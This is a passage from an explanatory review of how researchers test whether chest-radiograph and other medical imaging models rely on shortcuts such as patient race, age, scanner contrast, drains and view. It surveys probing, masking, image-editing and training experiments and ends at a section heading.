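Hospital records usually contain a patient's sex and age and often their race, so auditors can compare a model's error rates across these groups without labelling images by hand. Finding out whether the model uses these attributes is harder. An editor can paint a chest drain out of a radiograph, but can't remove the signs of age without changing the rest of the image, because age affects the bones, heart and lungs. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how much demographic information a model encodes, then looked for indirect evidence that its diagnoses rely on that information.

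### Recognising race from an image

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists generally assumed that such images do not reveal it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this, treating race as a social category and not a biological one. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest radiographs from hospitals that had supplied no training images, and somewhat lower on chest CT and mammograms.

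To explain this result, the researchers first tested whether other facts about the patient could predict race. Body-mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55, while the diagnostic labels and breast density combined with age each reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images.

Degrading the images also failed to isolate the cue the networks used to recognise race. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes much of the bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. When a filter kept only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, yet the networks still performed well. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Noise and blur reduced performance more, lowering the AUC to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72 respectively. Differences in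 equipment are an unlikely explanation, because networks trained on images from a single hospital site or a single type of machine could also recognise race.

Disease may contribute more than the label test suggests. When the researchers trained on data in which diseases were equally distributed across groups, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing data often means discarding images, however, so a smaller training set could account for part of the drop. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on known confounders, so the chest radiograph result may not apply to every type of image.

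Gichoya and colleagues conclude that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes for different groups. Their experiments did not test this, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities. They base the inference on earlier audits. For example, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that classifiers more often labelled sick patients from under-served groups as healthy. Models' ability to recognise race from chest radiographs and their unequal errors across groups are both well documented, but the ability need not cause the errors.

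### Why a successful probe is not enough

Researchers use a probe to test what a network encodes. To test for race, they freeze the network, replace the final layer that turns its internal features into a diagnosis, and train the new layer to predict race from the same features. If the predictions are accurate, the features contain information about race, but as with UNI and the source hospital, this does not show that any diagnosis depends on that information.

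Suppose a network has two features, x₁ and x₂. Its disease score is x₁ + x₂, while race corresponds to x₁ − x₂. Patients with features (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a disease score of 4, but x₁ − x₂ is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. A probe can identify race perfectly from these features, although the disease score does not depend on race.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed that this is a practical problem. They probed four versions of a DenseNet-121 for race, using CheXpert, a large collection of chest radiographs from Stanford. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

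| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on radiographs, so it cannot have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet its features predicted race as accurately as the disease models' features did. A successful probe therefore does not show whether a model uses race, although a failed one would be good evidence that it does not.

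Glocker and colleagues also re-examined the unequal errors. They set one threshold for all patients, at which 20% of those with an abnormality would be wrongly labelled "no finding". Among Black patients the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. But Black patients in CheXpert were also 5 to 8 years younger on average than patients in the other racial groups, and the network's features for younger patients resembled those for healthy ones. The researchers therefore drew new test sets from the same images, in which the racial groups were equal in size, similar in age and had equal disease rates. The rates for Black patients fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC-CXR.

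Resampling did not remove the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In CheXpert, the model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients, compared with 72% and 78% on the resampled test set. Differences in age and prevalence therefore explain most of the "no finding" gap but not this one. Even when these differences explain a gap, patients at the original hospital still experience it, because the hospital uses the model on its actual patients, not on a balanced sample.

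Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, to look for a connection between race and diagnosis. Race was much easier to predict from this network's features than from those of a network trained only on disease, but disease detection hardly changed. The main directions of variation in the features separated sex, disease and race. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, though some statistical tests linked race to the effusion score. They caution that their visual method could miss weak links.

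### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly a model encodes age. If the model's unequal accuracy comes from using age, this should change the inequality. They count an effect of age as a shortcut when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, a definition that allows for legitimate uses of age.

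Their main example is a network that detects pleural effusion on the NIH radiographs. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network to detect effusion, then freeze it and train a linear probe to predict age. The probe's mean error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gives an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age gets it down to 6.4, so the effusion network encodes age weakly.

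2. Measure how accuracy changes with age. Among patients with effusion, fit a logistic regression in which the log-odds of a positive prediction are α₁ + β₁ × age. Fit another, with slope β₀, among patients without effusion. The measure of unfairness, called separation, is

$$S = \frac{|\beta_1| + |\beta_0|}{2}$$

A value of 0 means that neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate rises or falls steadily with age. At S = 0.01, the odds change by about 10.5% (a factor of e^0.1) for every ten years of age.

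3. Train new networks with a second output that predicts age. Each update to the shared layers then combines two gradients,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{effusion}} + \lambda\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{age}}$$

where 𝓛 is the loss for each task. A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly. A negative λ pushes them to discard it. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of λ with five random starting points each, giving 125 networks.

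4. Freeze each network and measure its age encoding with a fresh probe, along with its separation and its AUC for effusion. Exclude networks with an AUC below 0.8, since a poor model can be fair by being equally wrong for everyone.

5. Calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the probe's age error and separation. A large error means weak encoding, so a negative correlation means that networks that encode age more strongly are less fair. This is the sign of a shortcut.

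The researchers checked the procedure by repeating it on two subsets of the patients, one chosen to widen the age difference between those with and without effusion and the other to remove it.

| Training data | Age difference | AUC for effusion | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.883 | +0.116 | 0.218 |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | below 0.001 |

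The test detected the shortcut where the researchers had strengthened it but not where they had removed it. The biased data also gave the highest AUC, so a developer choosing by AUC would have picked the version with the strongest shortcut.

Probes can give similar results for networks that rely on age to different degrees. Brown and colleagues selected networks whose probes had age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, which means that the networks encoded age about equally strongly. Those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, while those trained on biased data had 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

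The test also found that networks detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on CheXpert used race as a shortcut. The correlation was +0.469. It was positive because the researchers measured race encoding by AUC, which is higher when the encoding is stronger. Some of these networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so discouraging the encoding of race had no obvious drawback.

The result was different for a skin disease model. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its accuracy for acne varied by up to 53% per decade of age. But the correlation was only −0.177 (p = 0.075), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of this variation. Acne may look different in older patients, or the model may have had too few examples of it.

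The threshold makes the acne result look clearer than it is. Its coefficient is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and the p-value depends partly on how many networks the researchers trained. The test also does not measure how much harm a shortcut causes. Discouraging a network from encoding age may remove features that reflect both ageing and disease, so this intervention isolates a single factor less well than editing one object in an image does.

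### Corrections at one hospital and errors at another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether removing demographic information at one hospital makes results fairer elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, combining four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. For each network they measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease.

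Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in effusion and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax. These correlations support the idea that models use the information, but they are less direct evidence than Brown's test because a training setting could affect both encoding and fairness.

At the training hospital, ordinary networks missed cardiomegaly at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Corrections that prioritised the worst-performing group, or penalised the network for encoding age, closed the gap with a similar AUC. However, in the "no finding" task, models with more equal error rates tended to have larger gaps between groups in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates.

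Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy transferred consistently, but fairness did not. For effusion and age, networks that were fairer in Boston also tended to be fairer elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For pneumothorax and sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 pairings of a condition with a demographic attribute.

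Equalising a model's error rates across groups at one hospital does not ensure that they stay equal at another, because the correction does not account for conditions there. The gap at the new hospital equals the gap at the old one plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error rate. A network trained on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the model at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to correct.

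Developers choosing a model before deployment might still benefit from checking how much demographic information each candidate encodes. Across 42 combinations of test collection, task and attribute, the networks that encoded the least had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. The published p-value of 10⁻⁹³ is too small to come from a comparison of only 42 cases. It reflects 1,000 resamplings of those cases, so the direction of the result is more informative than its apparent certainty.

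### Later tests on foundation models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since tested foundation models, which are large pretrained networks such as the encoders in the previous section. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, they measured how much the diagnosis of ten findings depends on 24 patient attributes, including other diseases. They used linear regression to predict each feature from an attribute, subtracted the prediction, retrained a simple classifier on what remained, and recorded the drop in AUC.

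Across six models, sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the features, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race was predicted with an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. About half of the variation in these drops was explained by how closely the attribute was associated with a finding in the hospital's records. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps in AUC between sexes or age groups.

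These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. Kim's team kept the pretrained networks frozen, and four of the six had been trained on everyday photographs, while Yang's team trained whole networks for diagnosis. Kim's team also compared AUCs within demographic groups, which can miss a shortcut that changes error rates. If a model lowered every Black patient's score by the same amount, their ranking and AUC would stay the same, but more of those who were sick would fall below the threshold used for all patients.

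The small drops also do not prove that the original classifiers ignored race. A retrained classifier can replace the removed information with correlated features, and the subtraction removes only linear information. A small neural network could still recover race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. A more flexible removal method ranked five representative attributes in the same order, so the low ranking of sex and race is not entirely due to the linear method. All the data came from one hospital.

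*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a vision-language model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest radiographs. A probe predicted sex, age and race from the model's features more accurately than the radiologists did from the images. The model also underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients. These results do not establish a link between the encoded demographics and the unequal errors. Kim and colleagues examined CheXzero, a vision-language model that matches radiographs with phrases. They again found a large gap between racial groups, and removing race had little effect. CheXzero's training data overlapped with the test data, so they treat this as a descriptive check, not independent confirmation.

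### When age is evidence

Even a perfect test of whether a model relies on an attribute would not show whether that reliance is wrong. Age changes the risk of many diseases, and breast cancer is far more common in women. Brown and colleagues argue that ignoring such facts may make a model less clinically useful. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect, which would be zero only for some diseases.

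Brown and colleagues also warn that a model can give a real association, such as the one between sex and breast cancer, too much weight over clearer evidence in the image, and so miss the cancer in a man. They consider almost any use of race a likely shortcut because race is a social category. Yang and colleagues are more open to using race because it can affect health indirectly, for instance through income, but they add that such effects vary between places and periods. They think those who deploy a model should decide whether it uses race as a proxy for these effects.

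The same correlation can be legitimate in one hospital and spurious in another. In an invented example, 100 patients over 70 and 100 under 40 all have the same faint shadow on a chest radiograph. The records list pneumonia for 50 of the older patients and 25 of the younger ones. A well-trained model that uses age will give the two groups probabilities of 50% and 25%, so a threshold of 40% will flag all the older patients and none of the younger ones.

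In the first hospital, every patient had a CT scan and the records are correct. Younger patients with the shadow do have pneumonia less often, so age is valid evidence. Flagging them too would find 25 more cases but also raise 75 false alarms.

In the second hospital, 50 patients in each group had pneumonia, but doctors ordered scans for only half of the younger ones. The lower rate among younger patients comes from underdiagnosis, which the model reproduces. It misses 50 sick patients, but 25 of them count as correctly cleared when it is evaluated against the records, because their pneumonia was never recorded. Sampling can also produce a lower rate among younger patients when every diagnosis is correct, for example if they came from routine employment checks and the older patients came from an emergency department. The model's probabilities would then be right for that archive but too low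 for a young patient who arrives as an emergency.

Probes, resampled test sets and Brown's procedure would all give the same results in the first two hospitals, because their images and labels are identical. Glocker and colleagues note that resampling cannot correct systematic misdiagnosis and that correcting it requires new labels. In this example, getting those labels would mean scanning the younger patients whom doctors had not scanned.

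## Experiments that mask or edit the image

Many cues, unlike age, occupy a small area of a radiograph, such as a chest drain, or are a single property of the image, such as its contrast. Researchers can edit these cues to measure directly how much a model relies on them.

The reverse experiment removes the disease and leaves the cue. A model that detects the disease should change its answer, so one that doesn't must rely on something else. For example, the drain rule from the invented hospital would still output "pneumothorax" after an editor removed the air and left the drain.

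### Hiding the lungs

The simplest edit is to black out part of the image. (With a vision-language model, researchers can also withhold the whole image, as a later section describes.) *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) used 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The researchers kept a full version of each image and made four masked ones: one with the lungs blacked out along their outline, one with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, one showing only the lungs, and one showing only the rectangle. The rectangle matters because a black patch in the shape of a lung still reveals the lung's size and shape. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 on each version to recognise five findings.

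Every network did well on test images with the same masking as its training images. For pleural effusion, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, even when the lungs were masked. For pneumonia, the network trained with the whole rectangle blacked out had an AUC of 0.74. A logistic regression that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the area outside the lungs contained information beyond these three facts.

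Some of that information could be medically valid. The heart lies outside the lung outlines, and some of the fluid in an effusion may as well. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images with the various kinds of masking. The resident identified two of the 35 findings in the images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart. The test was small, and its single reader did not know the direction of the beam, but it suggests that the networks used information that doctors do not.

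Training a network on images with the lungs masked out shows what information the rest of the image contains. To find out whether an ordinary network uses this information, the researchers also tested the network trained on full images on the masked ones. For all five findings, it did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. On the lung-only images, it was close to chance or below it for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), effusion and pneumonia.

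This result could mean that the network relied on the area around the lungs, or that the black background disrupted it because no training image looked like that. The network trained on lungs alone did well on the same kind of image, so the lungs contained enough information for a diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues acknowledge that a mask can disturb features at the edge of the lungs. The first network's performance recovered only after they widened the visible area well beyond the lungs.

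Training on the lungs alone did not make the networks more robust either. On full images from the NIH collection, networks trained on isolated lungs had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. The test put the networks trained on isolated lungs at a disadvantage, because they had not been trained on full images.

### A shortcut in the right place

Masking can show that a model uses the wrong region of an image, but a shortcut can also lie within the right region. Sourget and colleagues found a possible example in glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. A cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone does not.

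The researchers repeated the masking experiment on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 retinal photographs. The AUC was 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone. It fell to 0.58 with the disc blacked out and to 0.44 with a rectangle around it blacked out. One would expect these results from networks that use the disc for diagnosis, and the results show no sign of a shortcut.

The researchers then changed the size of the masks in one class of images at a time. For the network trained on discs alone, every enlargement, even the smallest, raised the AUC to 1.0, so the size of the visible area could determine the network's answer. The experiment is less conclusive about the size of the disc itself, because a larger mask also uncovers a ring of retina that the training images did not show. Disc size varies between populations, and a network that used it would make more mistakes in some of them.

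### Detectors for contrast and sharpness

Masks cannot cover cues that extend over the whole image, such as contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Signs of disease also appear as differences in brightness. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, therefore trained networks to detect only contrast and sharpness.

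The researchers took 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and divided them at random into two equal classes. In one class they altered either the contrast or the sharpness. None of the images showed disease, so a network could distinguish the classes only by the alteration. They call such a network a "shortcut detective".

The researchers tested each detector in two ways on COVID-19 radiographs from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period, so contrast and sharpness should not have predicted the diagnosis. To pass the first test, a detector had to do no better than chance at separating positive from negative images, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 across five network designs. For the second test, the researchers altered the images of one class, and every detector then separated the classes perfectly.

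The researchers then applied the detectors to four other COVID-19 collections. An AUC far from 0.5 means the property differs between positive and negative images, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut.

| Collection | Sharpness detector | Contrast detector |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencia) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 |

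Computer scientists assembled COVIDx, a public collection, while medical professionals curated the other three. A classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others.

The detectors examine a dataset, not a diagnostic model. They show that COVIDx contains a shortcut based on contrast and sharpness, but the COVIDx classifier may have failed elsewhere because of other differences between the dataset's sources. A dataset can also pass this test and still contain another shortcut. DeGrave's networks trained on Valencian images generalised poorly, although the detectors found no clear difference in contrast or sharpness in the Valencian dataset. One advantage of the method is that developers can use it before they train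 a diagnostic model.

### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

Generative models allow more specific edits. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. If researchers add noise to a radiograph and give the model a text prompt, it can turn the noisy image into a new radiograph that resembles the original and fits the prompt.

The generator learns the same correlations as a classifier, so a prompt to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with two masks. An "edit" mask covers the pneumothorax, and the prompt takes effect only there. A "keep" mask covers the drain, and the method restores the original content beneath it at each step. The rest of the image may change slightly to avoid a visible seam.

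The researchers tested a classifier trained on CANDID-PTX, a pneumothorax collection in which only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. Its accuracy was 93.3% on the ordinary test set, which contained 16 such images. The editor produced 628 more, and on these the classifier's accuracy was 17.9%, which means it wrongly reported a pneumothorax in about 82% of them. The two accuracies measure slightly different things, because the ordinary test set also includes images with a pneumothorax.

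A similar experiment reproduced DeGrave's design, with COVID-19 images from Spain and negative ones from Boston. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on real test images. The researchers then edited the signs of COVID-19 out of 2,774 Spanish images, leaving everything outside the diseased areas unchanged. The classifier correctly called only 5.5% of the edited images negative. Masking the lungs could not have tested this, because the masked images would no longer have looked like radiographs of healthy people.

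### Adding findings with RoentMod

Drawing masks takes experts' time. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that needs only a radiograph and a short prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". The editor combines RoentGen, a diffusion model trained on MIMIC-CXR to generate chest radiographs, with a public method for modifying photographs. It required no further training.

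Two radiologists read 800 edited images without knowing the prompts and judged 93% of them realistic. They found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of the images edited to show an enlarged heart, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), pleural effusion, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. The editor was less reliable for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped both. In a second study that mixed real and edited images, 97% of the edited ones appeared realistic.

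The researchers then looked for models using one disease as a cue for another, a shortcut that the earlier audits had mostly ignored. They added one finding to each normal radiograph and recorded how the model's scores for all six findings changed. Models differ in how they scale their scores, so the researchers converted each score to a percentile within the whole collection.

The researchers tested four public models: two DenseNet-121 classifiers from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on NIH images and one on several collections, and two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+. When the researchers added findings to an image, all four models also gave higher scores to findings that had not been added. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when other findings were added. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for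 the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The classifier trained only on NIH images was less affected than the one trained on several collections.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of the TorchXRayVision classifier trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding | NIH: real only | NIH: with synthetic | PadChest: real only | PadChest: with synthetic |
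|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains were smaller on PadChest, where all the images came from another hospital, but five of the six findings improved. On CheXpert, the AUC rose by one to six points for the five findings that its labels cover. The researchers compared separately trained networks, one of which had 136,000 additional images, so these results do not establish how much of the gain came from weaker shortcuts. Ark+, which was trained on much larger collections, did better than the new network on PadChest for every finding except hernia.

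When the researchers added a single finding to an image, the new network's scores for other findings rose much less. But the network had also learned a new shortcut. Each synthetic training image contained one requested finding, so the network tended to underestimate other findings whenever one was present. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image to prevent this.

### Changing the view of the same patient

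Some cues, such as the view in a chest radiograph, are neither objects nor diseases. Staff take most chest radiographs from back to front (PA), usually with the patient standing, or from front to back (AP), often in bed. The view changes the appearance of the whole chest and can reflect how ill the patient is. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadCF, an editor that estimates how a patient's radiograph would have looked from the other view.

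RadCF treats an image x as the result of recorded attributes p (view, sex, age and effusion) and a variable u that represents everything else about the patient and the scan:

$$x = f(u, p), \qquad x' = f(u, p')$$

The method first runs the generator backwards to estimate u from the real image. It then changes one attribute, which turns p into p′, and runs the generator forwards with the same u. The output x′ is a counterfactual radiograph, an estimate of the same patient's image under a different condition.

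Xing and colleagues tested whether such images can expose a shortcut by building one into the training data. They selected NIH images so that the view predicted effusion to ten different degrees, and trained DenseNet-121 classifiers on each selection. Effusion appeared in 9.9% of AP images and 17.9% of PA images at the weakest setting, and in 0.6% and 81.0% at the strongest. They then changed the view of every test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed, the measure of reliance defined in the first section.

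The answer changed for 11% of images at the weakest setting and 47% at the strongest. Over the same range, the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. It was lower for the more biased classifiers, but a developer could not have told from the AUC alone that the view was responsible.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to reduce this reliance by adding images to the biased training data. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed with the view.

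| Added to the training data | Weak link | Medium link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Copies of rare combinations of view and effusion | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Cropped, rotated and recoloured copies | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Counterfactuals with the other view | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

Only the counterfactuals kept reliance on the cue low at every setting. The AUC on real images was about the same with and without them. At the strongest setting, however, the AUC differed between the two views by 7.1 points with counterfactuals and by 3.0 points with copies of the rare combinations. A model can therefore rely less on a cue and still perform unequally across the groups the cue defines.

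### Why a saliency map is not enough

Researchers must decide what to change before running the experiments above. They can make a saliency map without that decision and use it to find a cue to test, as happened with the left/right markers in DeGrave's study. A typical map shows the gradient ∂s/∂x for each pixel x, which measures how much the model's score s would change if that pixel changed slightly.

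A saliency map shows which pixels influence a model's score, but not which feature of those pixels the model uses. For example, a retinal photograph might show an optic disc 1.8 mm wide with a cup 0.9 mm wide, a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.5. If one model used this ratio and another used only the disc's width, both models' saliency maps would highlight the edge of the disc, because it affects both measurements. Enlarging the disc and cup by 20% would leave the ratio at 0.5, so only the second model's score would change.

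Sourget and colleagues encountered this problem with SHAP, a related method that covers patches of the image and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which seemed reassuring, but the experiment with larger masks cast doubt on how the networks used it. On chest radiographs, SHAP highlighted pacemakers in predictions of an enlarged heart, for which the networks also used the heart itself. But it also highlighted image edges for no apparent reason, and it may miss cues spread across the image, such as scanner noise.

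Gradient maps can also mislead researchers about the model itself. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which maps hardly changed after researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones. Such a map may reflect edges in the image more than the model's decision. Experts also have to inspect many maps to find a pattern.

A newer approach ranks named concepts instead of pixels. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model on separating normal from abnormal CheXpert radiographs. One of the highest-ranked concepts was "wiring", which corresponded to pacemaker wires and ECG leads. A named concept is easier to interpret than a bright patch, but the ranking depends on which concepts the researchers include. Sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, can also find cues inside a model.

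### Whether an edit changes only one thing

A model may respond to an edited image because the image looks artificial, or because the edit changed something besides the intended cue. Either response would look like reliance on the cue. Radiologists' approval of the edited images is only limited reassurance, since a model can detect differences that people cannot see.

RoentGen's images contain such differences. When Zhang and colleagues applied their detectors to real and synthetic normal radiographs, the contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, which separates the two sets as well as 0.95 would, with the ranking reversed. RoentMod uses RoentGen's weights, although it starts from a real image. Both foundation models in the RoentMod study tended to report oedema whichever finding the researchers had added, and unfamiliar contrast could be one reason.

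Cooke and colleagues compared pixel intensities before and after editing and found changes only in the expected regions. For the NIH classifier, changes in saliency maps also centred on the added finding. These checks make a general artefact from editing less likely, but a more direct test would be to pass normal radiographs through the editor with a prompt for a normal result.

The second problem is more serious for RoentMod. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added oedema and in 35% to 50% of those with other added findings. A model that gives these images a higher score for an enlarged heart may be right. The researchers excluded images with unintended findings only if those findings were outside the original eight, so the images with enlarged hearts remained. They compared the models' scores with the radiologists' readings, but the size of the shortcut is still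 uncertain wherever the edit adds a second disease. Enlarged hearts are a less plausible explanation for the large rises in pneumonia scores.

Pérez-García and colleagues addressed both problems by testing a second classifier on the same edited images. They had trained it on a different collection to classify and outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy was 93.7% on real images and 81.7% on the edited ones, on which the first classifier scored 17.9%. If the editor had left most pneumothoraces visible, or if any network would classify its artefacts as pneumothorax, the second classifier should have failed too. Its 12-point drop could come from a weaker shortcut or from imperfect edits, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out unwanted changes.

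As a control, Xing and colleagues flipped images horizontally, shifted them slightly or varied their brightness and colour, without changing the view. The number of answers that changed after these edits stayed about the same as the planted shortcut became stronger, while the number that changed after a change of view rose steadily. Editing artefacts alone cannot easily explain that rise, because the same editor produced the images at every setting.

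RadCF's edits are also imperfectly isolated. In the main comparison of editors, it changed the view successfully in 99.6% of images, but a separate classifier's output matched the original effusion status in only 72.6% of them. That classifier also makes mistakes on real images, so the edits don't explain all of the mismatch. Adding or removing an effusion was harder than changing the view, and six independent models classified between 32.0% and 47.2% of these edits as successful. The six models ranked the editors in largely the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than any single success rate.

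The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the attributes and the image, which researchers cannot verify from the images and labels alone. The variable u should contain no information about the view, but a probe predicted the original view from one version's estimate of u with an AUC of 0.967.

A classifier retrained on edited images may learn to recognise the editor's artefacts. Xing and colleagues therefore used one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to test the retrained classifier. The two versions may still share some artefacts, but this is a stricter check than in the RoentMod study, which used the same editor for both the training and the test images.

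These controls make comparisons between models more convincing than any single measure of reliance. If researchers used the same edited images to test a model before and after preference training, artefacts that affected both versions equally would cancel out. They would still need unrelated edits as a control, in case the training had made the model more sensitive to image changes in general.

| Method | What researchers must know beforehand | What it detects | What it misses |
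|---|---|---|---|
| Masking a region | Where the disease appears | Useful information outside that region and possible reliance on it | A wrong feature inside the region, such as disc size |
| Detector model | The suspected property and how to alter it | A link between that property and the labels in a dataset | Other cues, and whether a diagnostic model uses the link |
| Removing the disease and keeping the cue | The cue and the outlines of the areas to edit and keep | False alarms when the disease is gone | Cues that overlap with the disease |
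| Adding a finding | Which findings the editor can add reliably | Use of one disease as a cue for another | Hospital and scanner cues; extra findings can mislead |
| Counterfactual change of an attribute | Labels for the attribute and an assumed causal model | Answers that change with the attribute | Attributes that nobody recorded |
| Saliency maps and SHAP | No specific cue, but experts must review the maps | Influential regions | Which feature matters there, and cues spread over the image |
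| Concept ranking | A list of candidate concepts and a set of images | Named concepts linked to the answer | Concepts missing from the list |

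## Experiments that change the training

Editing an image can show that a trained model relies on a cue. To find out how the model came to rely on it, researchers change the training. They vary how often the cue accompanies the disease in the training images, train otherwise identical models at each setting, and test them all on the same images. Because the test images are the same, differences in pneumothorax size, which can mislead an audit, cannot explain why one model misses more pneumothoraces than another. Zech did this with five cohorts, and Xing and colleagues did it with biased selections from the NIH images.

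Researchers can also keep the correlation and penalise the model for using the cue. If the model then finds more undrained pneumothoraces, its use of the cue was causing it to miss them.

These experiments show how a correlation can affect a model, but not what happened at a particular hospital. The correlations they use are often stronger than real ones. Changing a correlation also means choosing different patients for the training set, which can itself affect the model.

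### Drain labels for CheXpert

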